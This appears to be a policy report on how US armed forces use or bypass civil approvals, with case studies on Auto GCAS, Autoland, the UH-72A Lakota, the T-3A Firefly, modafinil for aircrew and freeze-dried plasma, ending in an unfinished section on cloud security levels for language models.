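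Pilots feared that the system would pull up when they did not want it to, which could ruin an attack or cause a collision with a wingman. Pilots who did not trust the system would switch it off. The designers therefore made doing no harm their first priority, not impeding the mission their second and avoiding the ground their third.

Automatic recovery from a dive is difficult to time. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots, or 257 meters per second, loses about 180 meters of height every second. When it pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,700 meters and loses about 500 meters of height before it is level. A system that begins the recovery two seconds early takes away 360 meters that the pilot may need for aiming, and if it begins a second late, the aircraft hits the ground.

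To decide when the automatic recovery should begin, test pilots dived at the ground and noted when they felt they had to pull up. A recovery that began less than about one and a half seconds before the last possible moment did not bother pilots, because they would already have pulled up themselves. This research was worth doing because it dealt with the reason pilots might have refused the system, and no civil regulator could have done it for them.

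But it explains only part of the sixteen years between the 1998 flights and fielding. There was no funded plan to put the system into operational aircraft until 2003, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve their accident rates. A new test program followed and finished its flights in 2010. The F-35, a newer fighter, began receiving the system in 2019.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived at over 600 knots while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up. By the early 2020s the Air Force had credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Probably few of them would have recovered unaided, since the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted.

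The system saved more than ten pilots in about eight years, or somewhat over one per year. At that rate, it would have saved roughly 20 more if it had entered service soon after the 1998 tests. That figure is probably too high, because many F-16s of the time had analog flight-control computers that could not run the software without new hardware. Even half as many deaths would be a serious loss to result from a gap in funding.

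### Garmin Autoland

Civil aviation now has its own system that takes over when a pilot cannot fly. In May 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland on the Piper M600, a small turboprop that one pilot can fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather and runway length, announces the emergency over the radio, lands, stops and shuts down the engine.

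An emergency system can meet a strict safety target without being nearly perfect. For example, if a pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and the system fails on one landing in a thousand, the combined probability of a crash is one in a billion per flight hour. It is more important that the system never take over from a healthy pilot by mistake, which was also the main worry of the F-16's designers.

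Autoland first landed a plane in a real emergency in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver. The two pilots were conscious and let the system continue.

There seems to be no public record of any armed force ordering Autoland for its own aircraft by late 2026, more than six years after certification. The U.S. services fly military versions of the King Air, so the cost of adapting the system should be modest. But military transports normally have two pilots, and both are unlikely to collapse on the same flight unless the cabin loses pressure or fills with fumes. A service could reasonably decide that the money would save more lives elsewhere. That decision would be better if somebody had calculated the benefit, but the Defense Science Board found in 1997 that the services seldom made such calculations.

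## Aircraft bought with a civil certificate

The Army bases one of its surveillance aircraft on the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop. It buys the airplane with its FAA type certificate already in place, then adds sensors and radios. Vaughan, in *The Airworthiness Process For Commercial Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Aircraft*, explains that this gives soldiers a modern aircraft quickly and cheaply, because Army engineers can accept the FAA's work on the unmodified airplane.

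Engineers still have to find out how much of the civil certification work applies to the way the Army flies. The Army did this late for a helicopter it bought in 2006, but early enough to fix the problems it found. The Air Force skipped most of this step for a trainer it ordered in 1992. Three of the trainers crashed, killing six people, and the Air Force later decided to scrap the other 110.

### Configuration, usage and environment

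Under a 2021 bulletin to the offices that buy civil designs, *Commercial Derivative Aircraft Airworthiness*, the U.S. Air Force accepts an FAA type certificate when three things are consistent with what the FAA approved: the configuration (the design and everything installed in it), the usage (what crews do with the aircraft) and the environment (where they do it). Air Force engineers then do not repeat the FAA's evaluation, according to a companion circular, *Federal Aviation Administration Airworthiness Certification Process Overview* (2021). An aircraft that mainly carries passengers must have and keep FAA certification. Other civil designs must have it as far as is practical.

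When an aircraft or its military use doesn't match the civil certificate, the Air Force still relies on the certificate for whatever it covers. The program office draws a line, which the Air Force calls the airworthiness seam, between what the FAA will approve and what military engineers must assess. If military use affects a part that the FAA has approved, the Air Force may have to assess that part again.

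Using an aircraft differently can matter even if nobody alters it. Vaughan describes a typical civil flight as a takeoff, a climb, a long cruise and a landing, and says that Army flying is often more severe, so parts may wear out sooner and need more frequent inspection. In aluminum, the fatigue damage from each load cycle rises with roughly the fourth power of the stress, though the exponent varies. If military maneuvers raise the stress on a wing fitting by 20%, each cycle does about twice as much damage (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). A fitting that would last 20,000 hours in civil use would then last a little under 10,000.

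A modified aircraft can lose its civil certificate. If it differs enough from the approved design, the FAA removes its serial number from the certificate's data sheet. The Air Force then stops treating it as a civil derivative and has to assess it against the military airworthiness handbook.

The rule depends on how accurately the program office describes the planned flying. An office that calls a demanding job "pilot training", because civilians also train pilots, will wrongly conclude that the military flying matches civilian flying.

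### How the FAA certifies the military version

A company that wants to modify a civil aircraft for the military applies to the FAA's Military Certification Office in Wichita, Kansas. The FAA accepts the application only if an armed service has sponsored the project in writing. Most applicants want a supplemental type certificate, which approves a major change to an existing design.

The FAA can approve military equipment at four levels:

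| Level | What the FAA approves | What the Air Force must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The equipment, its installation and its operation | Nothing more, if configuration, usage and environment match |
| Limited | The same, but only the military may operate it | Sometimes, whether the equipment does its job |
| Safe carriage | The equipment switched off, with its wiring capped and stowed | Whether it is safe to operate |
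| Provisions only | The structure, attachment points and power supply, with no equipment installed | Installation and operation |

The military GPS receivers described in an earlier section could get limited approval. The FAA cannot easily test a receiver for encrypted signals, so it may ask the Air Force to state that the receiver performs as specified. The FAA still checks everything else, such as the software, the mounting and interference with other systems. A gun would get provisions-only approval at most. The FAA can certify that the airframe is strong enough for the loads the Air Force has specified, but military engineers have to assess the firing.

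Military equipment often comes with incomplete records because its makers tested it to military specifications and worked outside any FAA-approved quality system. The applicant has to compare those tests with the civil requirements and may have to run more. The FAA doesn't accept the argument that the equipment resembles something already approved. It also generally won't write a special rule for a feature with no civil use, so the armed service has to set the standard for that feature.

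The company applies for the civil certificate, and the FAA may not pass the company's proprietary data to the armed service. The Air Force therefore tells its program offices to secure access to the data in the contract. Without that clause, the official who accepts the aircraft might never see the evidence behind the certificate.

### The Army's Lakota helicopter

In 2006 the Army chose a version of the Eurocopter EC145, a civil helicopter, to replace its old Hueys and Kiowas in jobs such as medical evacuation within the United States. It named the aircraft the UH-72A Lakota. Nextgov's *Who Wants a Nondeployable Helicopter?* (2013) puts the contract at $3 billion for a little over 345 aircraft.

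The Army did no dedicated developmental testing of the Lakota helicopter, the engineering trials that normally come before an operational test. In March 2007 an air ambulance unit flew three Lakotas for almost three weeks around Fort Irwin, in the California desert. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) described the results in *UH-72A Lakota Light Utility Helicopter*, a summary of its July 2007 report.

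Crews completed 14 of 18 difficult missions and found the helicopter easy to fly. It was more reliable than the Army had required, and it outperformed the aircraft it was replacing. Much of this was predictable from its civil certificate and years of civil use.

The cabin was too hot, though. The Associated Press reported in November 2007 that the cockpit had risen above 104 °F in 80-degree weather, the point above which the Army expected the communication, navigation and flight control systems to overheat and possibly shut down. Nothing failed in nearly 23 hours of testing, which DOT&E attributed to the moderate weather.

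The Army returned to the desert for two days in June to measure the heat inside the Lakota. DOT&E's *Light Utility Helicopter (LUH)*, its 2007 annual entry on the program, reports that the cockpit was up to 15 to 24 °F hotter than the outside air and the cabin up to 8 to 16 °F hotter. The Lakota was also hotter than the Black Hawk, the Huey and the Kiowa. With those differences, the cockpit could pass 104 °F once the outside air reached somewhere between 80 and 89 °F. The Army wanted the helicopter to lift its full loads at 95 °F, when the cockpit could have been at 110 to 119 °F.

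The FAA had taken heat into account, and the flight manual included a warning that some avionics would run for only 30 minutes once they were too hot. Most civil EC145s have air conditioning, so their operators had little reason to notice the problem. Their good experience was with a different configuration from the Army's, which had no air conditioning. The 30-minute limit could have applied to an Army crew in the desert on any summer afternoon.

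Testers also found problems unrelated to heat. Two of the five medical evacuation missions failed because the medic did not have enough room to treat a patient. With two stretchers aboard, there was no space for cardiopulmonary resuscitation and nowhere to hang an intravenous bag. The Lakota also couldn't lift the required 2,200 pounds externally, or 1,250 pounds internally, at 4,000 feet and 95 °F.

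Eighteen missions is a small sample, and 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52% to 94%. This hardly matters for the main findings, because simple measurements of size and temperature would have been enough to establish them. Developmental testing, or an afternoon's trial with a medic and two stretchers, could have revealed them before the contract. DOT&E said that developmental testing would have caught many of the deficiencies before the operational test.

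At first the Army planned sun shades and better ventilation. It also told the Associated Press it would take the highly unusual step of adding air conditioners to many of the helicopters. The retrofit would cost at least $10 million, about a third of one percent of the contract. DOT&E's 2008 entry of the same title lists the changes the Army chose. Every Lakota would get shades over the pilots' seats, extra window vents and a kit for flying with the cabin doors open, while the medical and VIP aircraft would get air conditioning. The 81 medical helicopters would also get overhead rails, better lighting and more room for stretchers. After more testing in May 2008, DOT&E judged that the changes dealt with both problems, although the improved cabin was meant for intensive treatment of only one of two patients aboard.

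The Army fielded the Lakota without waiting for these fixes. Its first unit had all six of its helicopters in April 2007, a month after the test, and the decision on full-rate production followed in August. The test therefore added very little delay, and the Army could still correct most of the fleet on the production line.

The Army meant to fly the Lakota only in "non-hostile" environments, so it did not require the helicopter to survive bullets or put it through live-fire testing. For the same reason, it could use the FAA's crash standards and most of the FAA's flight limits. This was a sensible way to use a civil certificate for flying patients and officials at home, where a Lakota costs less to run than a Black Hawk, but it left the Army with more than 300 helicopters that it could not send to war.

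### The Air Force's Firefly trainer

The Air Force used a military Cessna, the T-41, to test whether future officers could learn to fly before sending them to jets. In 1989 a review recommended a more demanding aerobatic airplane. In April 1992 the Air Force chose the Firefly, a two-seat British trainer from Slingsby Aviation, and called it the T-3A. It bought 113 and based about half at Hondo, Texas, and half at the Air Force Academy in Colorado.

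According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Broad Area Review of the Enhanced Flight Screening Program* (1998), officials regarded the Firefly as a proven trainer because Britain and Canada used it, so they waived the early milestones, the developmental testing and the initial operational test. They approved the purchase before any operational testing of the aircraft they were buying. The Inspector General commented that a buyer can often skip testing when it uses an unmodified product in the environment it was designed for, but that the Firefly purchase met neither condition.

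In today's terms, all three parts of the rule had changed:

- Configuration: Slingsby fitted a 260-horsepower engine for flying at high altitude. The Firefly that Air Force pilots first tried in 1990 had 200 horsepower.
- Usage: Students taxied long distances slowly, which wore the brakes. Pilots ran the electric fuel pump continuously, although its purpose was mainly to back up another pump.
- Environment: The Academy's airfield is so high that the thin summer air is like the air at 8,000 feet.

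The Firefly's safety record was also worse than "proven trainer" suggests. The Inspector General's list of accidents shows twelve fatal Firefly crashes worldwide from 1984 to 1990, which killed 19 people. Most of the crashes happened during aerobatics or spins, the maneuvers the Air Force wanted the airplane for.

The Air Force also had a specific warning about the engine. When its pilots evaluated the 260-horsepower version in 1991, the engine stopped by itself while the aircraft was on the ground on three of seven flights. The evaluators blamed vapor lock, in which fuel boils in the lines and blocks the flow. On another flight the engine quit in the air, and the pilot restarted it while recovering from a spin. The final report still called the Firefly suitable and treated its engine trouble as a minor criticism.

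Slingsby ran most of the next test, in late 1993, with some help from an Air Force test wing. They flew mainly in Texas and did only limited work at a high airfield in New Mexico. The test wing recommended that the operational testers fly typical student flights at the Academy before students did, paying particular attention to practice forced landings.

The T-3A's operational test ran from February to August 1994, entirely at Hondo. Late deliveries cut its first phase from 14 weeks to five, and then the Air Force grounded the fleet for 50 days because engines kept stopping on the ground. The program office had no money to extend the test. Only 15.8% of the aircraft were fully ready for their mission, against a target of 81%, and the testers concluded that the T-3A was effective but not suitable. Deliveries to the Academy began in January 1995, and the first T-3A crashed before testing began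 there a year later.

| Date | What the crew was doing | What the accident board's president concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 1995 | A planned spin | The instructor did not apply the rudder that would have stopped the spin, and his training had not prepared him to notice the mistake |
| September 30, 1996 | A practice forced landing | The engine quit for an unknown reason, and the aircraft stalled too low for the instructor to recover |
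| June 25, 1997 | A turn before landing | The aircraft went out of control for an unknown reason, and the main cause was the instructor's failure to recognize this and correct it at once |

Each of the three crashes killed two people and involved an aircraft from the Academy. The Air Force also ran separate safety investigations, but the law keeps their reports private. On July 23, 1997, another engine stopped as a T-3A approached to land at the Academy. The Air Force suspended T-3A flying the next day.

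The Air Force counted 65 unexplained engine stoppages in its Slingsby T-3A trainers, eight of them in flight. Eleven of the twelve stoppages between May and July 1995 were at the Air Force Academy. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an engineering firm hired in 1996, flew two instrumented aircraft for more than 110 hours and recorded only one stoppage, which it could not reproduce. It then replaced the fuel lines with transparent ones and filmed bubbles passing through to the engine. SAIC and an Air Force engine laboratory agreed that the stoppages came from a combination of vaporizing fuel, low fuel pressure and sometimes the wrong mixture of fuel and air, rather than from any single part. A stronger spring that Slingsby had fitted in 1994 to cure the stoppages seemed to restrict the flow of fuel.

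The civil certificate itself had weaknesses. British regulators certified the T-3A Firefly in December 1993, mostly on data from the contractor, and the FAA accepted their finding under an agreement between the two countries. In 1997 SAIC checked the design against the American rules, and the two regulators then agreed that nine features might not comply, including the pressure drop in the fuel system and a vent that could let fuel vapor into the cockpit. A careful military review would have been useful even if the Air Force had flown the Firefly as a civilian flying school would.

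It is harder to say how many of the six deaths testing would have prevented. The second crash is the most likely to have been preventable, because it involved both an engine failure and the maneuver the test wing had singled out. More work on spins might have improved the instructor's training before the first crash. Nobody knows what started the third.

The accident rate doesn't settle whether the T-3A was a dangerous aircraft. Its rate of 3.52 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours was more than twice the 1.58 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in American general aviation in 1993. But the T-3A's rate is based on only three accidents, and at the general aviation rate, a fleet flying as many hours would have three or more fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Still, the Air Force had good reason to expect a better record than the average private pilot's, since the T-41 had gone more than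 20 years without a fatal accident.

Air Force pilots found the engine problem nine months before the service chose the Firefly as the T-3A, and its operational testers found it again in 1994. By then the Air Force had a contract for 113 aircraft and a schedule for training students, who started flying the T-3A in July 1994, before the operational test was over. A test after the purchase can still lead to repairs, but it is much less likely to make the buyer reject the product.

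The Inspector General made 48 recommendations and expected the T-3A to fly again after repairs. The Air Force had set aside $6.2 million for the fuel system, including new fuel lines and a better position for the electric pump, but it did not make the fleet airworthy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force formally grounded the T-3A in October 1999 and later announced that it would scrap the remaining aircraft. It had originally estimated the purchase at $57 million.

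### What slows the civil route

Both of these aircraft reached their users soon after the service chose them, but civil designs that need heavy modification can take much longer. For *Life Cycle Management of Military Commercial Derivative Aircraft* (2023), Clayton, Younossi and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, interviewed experts from the Air Force, the FAA and industry. They found that more changes to the civil design could complicate certification. Program office staff also varied in how well they understood the FAA's process, so some might expect things the FAA could not provide. The researchers advised the Air Force to consult the Military Certification Office before deciding to buy an aircraft, and to make only the modifications the mission needs.

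The commercial route is supposed to save money later, because an air force can share spare parts and repair shops with airlines. Clayton and colleagues found very little data on whether the Air Force has actually saved anything. Low (2012) had the same difficulty eleven years earlier in *Impact of Decision Criteria on Federal Aviation Administration Certification*, an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis on when an aircraft's FAA certificate is worth keeping. Many of the benefits were hard to measure, so Low had to survey experts for their judgment. The Air Force therefore requires programs to pursue FAA certification wherever practical without good figures on what it gains. The safety argument for certification is stronger than the savings argument, since the FAA's engineers provide an independent check that the military doesn't have to staff.

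### A civil airship for the Navy

Civil certification can also be slow when the regulator has no standard for the product. The Airlander 10 is a hybrid airship, which gets part of its lift from helium and part from the flow of air over its hull. It began as a U.S. Army surveillance project. The Army canceled the project in 2013, and Hybrid Air Vehicles, a British company, bought the airship to develop it for civil use. In the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Above and Beyond*, Navarro (2025) uses the Airlander to work out how the Navy, which last flew an airship in 1962, could approve such an aircraft.

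The European Union's aviation regulator has written a special standard for gas airships by combining parts of its existing ones, and the British regulator has adopted it, but the FAA hasn't. The FAA could accept the standard, add requirements or reject it, and Navarro regards this decision as the critical step. If the FAA delays, the Pentagon could rely on the approval of any foreign military that buys the airship first, such as Britain's.

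Navarro's plan has five phases and starts once the FAA has certified the airship. The Navy would plan the program, then compare the civil evidence with its own criteria and issue an interim flight clearance. It would next fly the airship under restrictions, add its military equipment, and finally grant permanent clearance. Navy engineers would have the most work to do on radio interference and carrying weapons, which the civil standard does not address.

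By one estimate, the Airlander 10 will enter civil service in 2028 or 2029. Navarro adds the five years that the Pentagon's middle-tier route allows and arrives at 2033 or 2034. Five years is the legal maximum, and Navarro thinks the work could go faster on an aircraft with no hydraulics or turbine engines. The start date is much less certain, because it depends on a company finishing its first certified aircraft and on an American regulator adopting a standard for it. The Navy has not decided to buy one.

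Navarro also gives a reason not to hurry. In 1921 the U.S. Navy was about to take over the British-built airship R-38. The builders had made military modifications without strengthening the structure for the extra weight. The project was late and over budget, so officials shortened the trials, against the initial judgment of the British officer in charge of the flying, and planned to finish the tests in the United States. On its last test flight in England the airship broke in two and exploded, killing 44 of the 49 people aboard.

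## A wakefulness drug accepted late and a blood product wanted early

The FDA approved modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, in December 1998, and the U.S. Air Force first let some of its aircrew take it five years later. The order was reversed for freeze-dried plasma, a powder that a medic can mix with water and give to a bleeding soldier. American forces had emergency permission to use it in combat from July 2018, but the FDA did not license a freeze-dried plasma until July 2026.

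### The pills pilots already had

Some military flights last longer than a person can comfortably stay awake. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004) covers 75 bomber pilots who attacked targets in Iraq in 2003. Their flights lasted about 17 hours from one airfield and about 35 from the other. In *Program keeps pilots awake, alert*, an article for the Air Force's own news agency, Elliott (2003) reported that the service's safety officials had counted 391 aircraft accidents between 1991 and 2002 in which fatigue played a part.

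The Air Force authorized small doses of amphetamine for tired pilots as early as 1961. It suspended all stimulants in 1996 and allowed them again in 2001, after a survey of pilots from the 1991 Gulf War and four placebo-controlled studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2021). So for at least the first two years of modafinil's five-year delay, the Air Force was giving its pilots no stimulants.

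After 2001, pilots could take dextroamphetamine, a form of amphetamine that had kept helicopter pilots flying well through 40 and even 64 hours without sleep. But it raises heart rate and blood pressure, and some people become dependent on it. Modafinil seemed less likely to be addictive, which was a reason to want it, but not an urgent one. The wait for it probably did pilots little harm.

### What approval for narcolepsy left open

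The FDA approved modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people very sleepy during the day, and later for sleepiness from shift work. Narcolepsy patients have a lot to gain from the drug, but the Air Force would be giving it to healthy pilots, so it needed to know whether modafinil could maintain their flying performance through a night without sleep.

Side effects also matter more in a cockpit, because a patient who feels sick can lie down and ask for a smaller dose, while the pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody to hand the controls to. The Air Force's flight surgeons (the doctors who look after aircrew) lacked evidence from pilots. The FDA was not stopping them, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that is not on its label.

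The first trial in pilots suggested that the worry about side effects was justified. Helicopter pilots took three 200-milligram doses during 40 hours awake and flew a simulator as well or nearly as well as when rested, but some complained of nausea, dizziness and vertigo.

### The F-117 trial

Caldwell, Caldwell and colleagues (2004), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil for Sustaining Alertness and Simulator Flight Performance*, tested half that dose. They kept ten pilots of the F-117, a single-seat stealth attack aircraft, awake for 37 hours. The pilots took 100 milligrams at midnight, 5 a.m. and 10 a.m. They flew a simulator at 11 p.m., before the first pill, and then four more times at five-hour intervals.

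The simulator showed the pilots a dark night with no visibility and no turbulence, and the researchers turned the autopilot off, so any deviation came from the pilot. The computer recorded values such as altitude, airspeed and heading twice a second. For each maneuver, the researchers squared the deviations from the target, averaged them and took the square root. This measure gives one large deviation more weight than several small ones with the same total.

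Compared with the 11 p.m. flight, performance fell by an average of 27% on modafinil and 82% without it. The drug helped on six of eight maneuvers, most clearly after 24 to 32 hours awake. In an earlier study of F-117 pilots who took no drug, nobody crashed or came close to it, but the pilots flew worst between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. on the second day. Woodring reports in *Air Force scientists battle aviator fatigue* that the timing surprised the researchers, who had expected the trouble much sooner.

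The design was a compromise because the commander could not spare many pilots for long. The researchers brought back five men from the earlier study and used their old results as the untreated half of the comparison, so those pilots were needed for three days instead of five. The other five were new, and took modafinil in their first session and a placebo in their second. Practice in the simulator would therefore have improved the modafinil results in one group and the placebo results in the other, which is a decent way to balance its effect. But in half of the comparison flights, the pilots had taken no pill and knew it.

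The trial revealed more about performance than about safety. The researchers had side-effect questionnaires for both conditions from only the five new pilots, who reported 11 complaints on modafinil and 14 on placebo. One felt slightly sick on modafinil. Even if none of five people has a given side effect, its true rate among pilots could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

Nine of the ten pilots could not tell whether they had taken the drug. Caldwell and colleagues worried that a pilot who felt no effect might stop taking it or take too much, and the remedy was to warn pilots. A narcolepsy clinic would have had little reason to look for this problem.

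### Permission, and what "voluntary" means

On December 2, 2003, the Air Force approved modafinil for certain bomber missions but held back approval for fighters until there was more research. Starting with bombers makes sense because they have at least two pilots. Caldwell and colleagues recommended modafinil as an addition to dextroamphetamine rather than a replacement, since 100 milligrams did not seem to work as well as the older drug. A later trial, *Modafinil as a replacement for dextroamphetamine for sustaining alertness*, kept 18 helicopter pilots awake for 40 hours and found that both drugs beat a placebo, without side effects that would worry a flight surgeon.

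Other air forces took longer to approve modafinil. Singapore's did so in 2011, and the Dutch military authorized it in 2015, but only for fighter pilots on one deployment.

Pilots in every U.S. service may refuse these drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service in 2021, stimulants needed approval from the flight surgeon, the medical chain of command and an officer ranked colonel or higher. The flight surgeon issues a limited number of pills and collects any that are left. Pilots normally try the drug on the ground first, which clears them individually, as a waiver does after eye surgery.

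Under the Air Force's consent form for dextroamphetamine in the early 2000s, a pilot could decline the drug without punishment, but a commander could then find the pilot unfit for the mission on a flight surgeon's advice. That puts real pressure on someone whose squadron is short of pilots and whose career depends on flying. The rule makes some sense, though, because a commander would be reckless to send an exhausted pilot on a 35-hour flight with no means of staying alert, whatever the pilot's reasons for declining.

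Dextroamphetamine pills became a public controversy in January 2003, when the Air Force held a hearing over two F-16 pilots who had mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The pilots' lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired their judgment. The first approval of modafinil came eleven months later.

When the military orders people to take a drug that is unapproved, or approved but not for that use, federal law requires it to tell them. Since 1998, only the President has been able to waive the requirement for their consent in a particular military operation. The military avoids this process if taking the pill is voluntary.

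The best combat evidence comes from the Navy. Craig Schallhorn (2020), in *Vigilance Aid Use and Aircraft Carrier Landing Performance*, studied 79 carrier pilots flying against the Islamic State. (He is not the Steven Schallhorn who ran the laser trials.) After testing a 200-milligram dose on the ground, the pilots could take the drug on combat flights, but not in training, and could repeat the dose once. Fifty-seven took it on at least one combat flight, and they reported no unwanted effects.

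Landing officers grade every carrier approach from zero to five. The average was 3.87 on flights with modafinil and 3.86 without. Pilots took the drug when they felt tired, so the similar grades could mean that it brought them back to normal, that a carrier landing is frightening enough to wake anybody up, or that the drug made no difference. It is reassuring that no side effects were reported, but pilots tested the drug on the ground first, and those who complained might have lost access to it. With only 57 users, about 5% of pilots could still have trouble in the air.

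The Air Force accepted modafinil five years after the FDA did, and 23 years later civil aviation still has not. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 update states that FAA rules do not permit stimulants, and the National Academies attribute the prohibition to safety concerns and the difficulty of supervision. Airlines need the drug much less because they can add a relief crew or cancel the flight.

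### Plasma without a freezer

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, carries proteins called clotting factors that stop bleeding. Badly injured people use up these factors, and the fluids medics give them dilute what remains. This affects about 40% of combat casualties who need transfusions, according to *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (De Paoli and Bissohong, 2026), the FDA's memo on the first licensed product. Uncontrolled bleeding is the leading cause of preventable death on the battlefield and typically kills within two hours.

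Hospitals keep plasma frozen at −18 °C or below and take 20 to 30 minutes to thaw it, but a medic on foot cannot store or thaw frozen plasma. Freeze-drying removes the water and leaves a powder that keeps without a freezer, and the medic adds sterile water when a casualty needs plasma.

British and American forces used more than 6.5 million units of plasma in the Second World War, according to *Lessons Learned From the Battlefield and Applicability to Veterinary Medicine*. But manufacturers pooled plasma from many donors and had no test for hepatitis. If one donor in a hundred carried a virus and each batch mixed plasma from 50 people, the chance that a batch was contaminated would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The United States had withdrawn the product by 1968.

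The French military kept using dried plasma in its war in Indochina. It stopped production in 1985 because of HIV and later resumed it, treating the plasma to reduce the risk from viruses and bacteria. Israeli military medics also gave dried plasma at the point of injury. *Pre-hospital intra-osseous freeze dried plasma transfusion* (Rottenstreich, Malka and colleagues, 2015) describes a 13-year-old girl with gunshot and grenade wounds who received dried plasma through a needle in the bone when her blood pressure was too low to measure.

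American forces had no licensed product. By 2017 some special operations units were carrying the French one under an investigational protocol, which lets doctors use a product the FDA has not approved while collecting data on it. Such protocols generally require informed consent, records of each use and reports to the FDA. A small force with highly trained medics can meet these requirements, but they would be hard to meet across a whole army, since every soldier who might be shot would have to consent in advance.

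### The 2017 dispute

The FDA could already authorize unapproved products in an emergency, but Congress had written that power for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, not ordinary bullets and bombs. So some of the FDA slowness that the Pentagon had been criticizing came from the statute.

In November 2017, House and Senate negotiators added a provision to the annual defense bill to fill this gap. It would have let the Secretary of Defense authorize unapproved medical products for troops outside the United States without the FDA's agreement. The FDA and members of the committees that oversee it objected. Within weeks Congress passed a second bill, Public Law 115-92, which removed this power before anyone had used it. The President signed both bills in December.

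The compromise extended the FDA's emergency power to threats such as gunfire and required the agency to work with the Pentagon to speed up the products that troops needed most. Among the first was the French dried plasma, which the FDA authorized in July 2018, seven months after the law. The authorization covered bleeding or failed clotting in US military personnel during emergencies involving "agents of military combat" (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Grants EUA to Freeze-Dried Plasma for DoD Use*). The FDA later authorized a second dried plasma, octaplasLG Powder.

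### Why the two sides disagreed

An army doctor who loses a patient for lack of plasma knows the soldier's name, knows that French medics carry the product, and can tell a general about it. The FDA gets reports of people harmed by products it has approved, but nobody files a report on a patient who died because a product was not available. Patients with a chronic disease can organize and lobby, but people who will be shot or crash a car next year can't, because they don't know it will happen to them.

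With modafinil, the visible harm would come from using the product rather than withholding it. A crash after a pilot took a pill would be a scandal, while a crash caused by tiredness would be seen as another accident with several contributing factors. This may partly explain why the Air Force moved slowly on the drug and the Pentagon pushed hard for the plasma.

The two sides also had different patients in mind. In a 2018 American trial of ordinary thawed plasma aboard air ambulances, 23% of patients who got it died within 30 days, compared with 33% of those who did not. Suppose dried plasma works as well, but one unit in a thousand causes a fatal infection, a hypothetical and pessimistic rate. Giving it to a thousand bleeding soldiers with no other plasma would save about 100 and kill one, while giving it to a thousand hospital patients who could get thawed plasma instead would save no additional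 lives and still kill one. The FDA therefore restricts the licensed product to cases where other plasma is unavailable.

The benefit of giving plasma before patients reach hospital is uncertain. A smaller American trial, in which ambulance journeys were short, found no benefit. *The role of freeze-dried plasma in a world of whole blood* reports that a French randomized trial found the dried product feasible and safe to give before hospital, but did not show that it prevented clotting failure. Plasma has the best chance of helping during long evacuations, which the Pentagon was planning for.

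The FDA argued that it should keep the decision because its scientists had the expertise to judge these products and troops deserved an independent check as much as civilians did. The second argument is stronger, because an unconscious casualty cannot consent and someone must have examined the product beforehand.

The military is also badly placed to notice some kinds of harm. Hepatitis from a transfusion may not make a soldier ill until years later, after they have left the service. If bacteria get into a bag of plasma, a field surgeon will probably blame the infection on the wound. Factory inspections are much better at finding such faults, and the FDA did find them when it inspected the first American manufacturer.

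### The license

That manufacturer was a subsidiary of Teleflex, a medical device company, and its product is called Ezplaz. The company filed the last part of its application in January 2021. FDA inspectors visited in May and listed 14 problems, including that the company had not properly shown that the bag kept the plasma sterile during freeze-drying. In September the FDA declined to approve the product on manufacturing grounds alone.

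| Period | Who had the next move | Length |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2021 | The FDA, reviewing the application | 7 months |
| September 2021 to September 2025 | The company, correcting the faults | 49 months |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | The FDA, reviewing the new version | 10 months |

The FDA had the application for 17 of the 66 months, including six weeks of a government shutdown. It was also partly responsible for the rest of the time, because until July 2025 it expected another study in healthy volunteers, which it then decided would not be informative.

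The FDA licensed Ezplaz on July 29, 2026, with little direct evidence. The company had tested it in 24 healthy volunteers, using their own plasma, and had no data on whether it helped injured patients. None had a serious reaction, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. De Paoli and Bissohong relied heavily on trials of similar products and on military use since 2018, so the emergency authorization helped supply evidence for the civilian license. The company must still run a safety study large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds of dangerous blood clots.

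Even with the license, the armed forces have some testing of their own to do. Ezplaz keeps for 12 months at 2 to 25 °C, but a medic's pack in an Iraqi summer can be well above 25 °C for most of the day. After a year at 25 °C, one of the product's clotting factors was 39% below the level in fresh frozen plasma, compared with 22% below at 4 °C.

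## Large language models on military networks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes new text in response to a request. No American regulator has to approve such models, so an armed force that wants to use one has no civilian approval to rely on.

A regulator would find it hard to approve a general-purpose language model the way the FDA approved modafinil for narcolepsy, because the model has no stated use. It can fill in a travel claim, summarize an intelligence report and rank targets, and it may be reliable at one of these tasks and poor at another. So a military has to find out for itself whether the model is accurate, whether its people will use it sensibly and whether it is secure. The Pentagon has a long-established procedure for assessing security, but not for the other two.

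### Security levels for cloud services

Companies run the largest models in data centers and sell access over a network, which makes the models cloud services. The US government checks such services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in 2011. An independent assessor tests a company's service against a government list of security controls, such as encryption, login rules and activity logs. Any federal agency can then reuse the assessment instead of paying for its own. FedRAMP has low, moderate and high sets of controls, and the set that applies depends on how much harm a breach would do.

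The Pentagon adds stricter rules of its own and sorts services by the data they may hold. (Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.)

| Impact Level | Data the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified data of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems |
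| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

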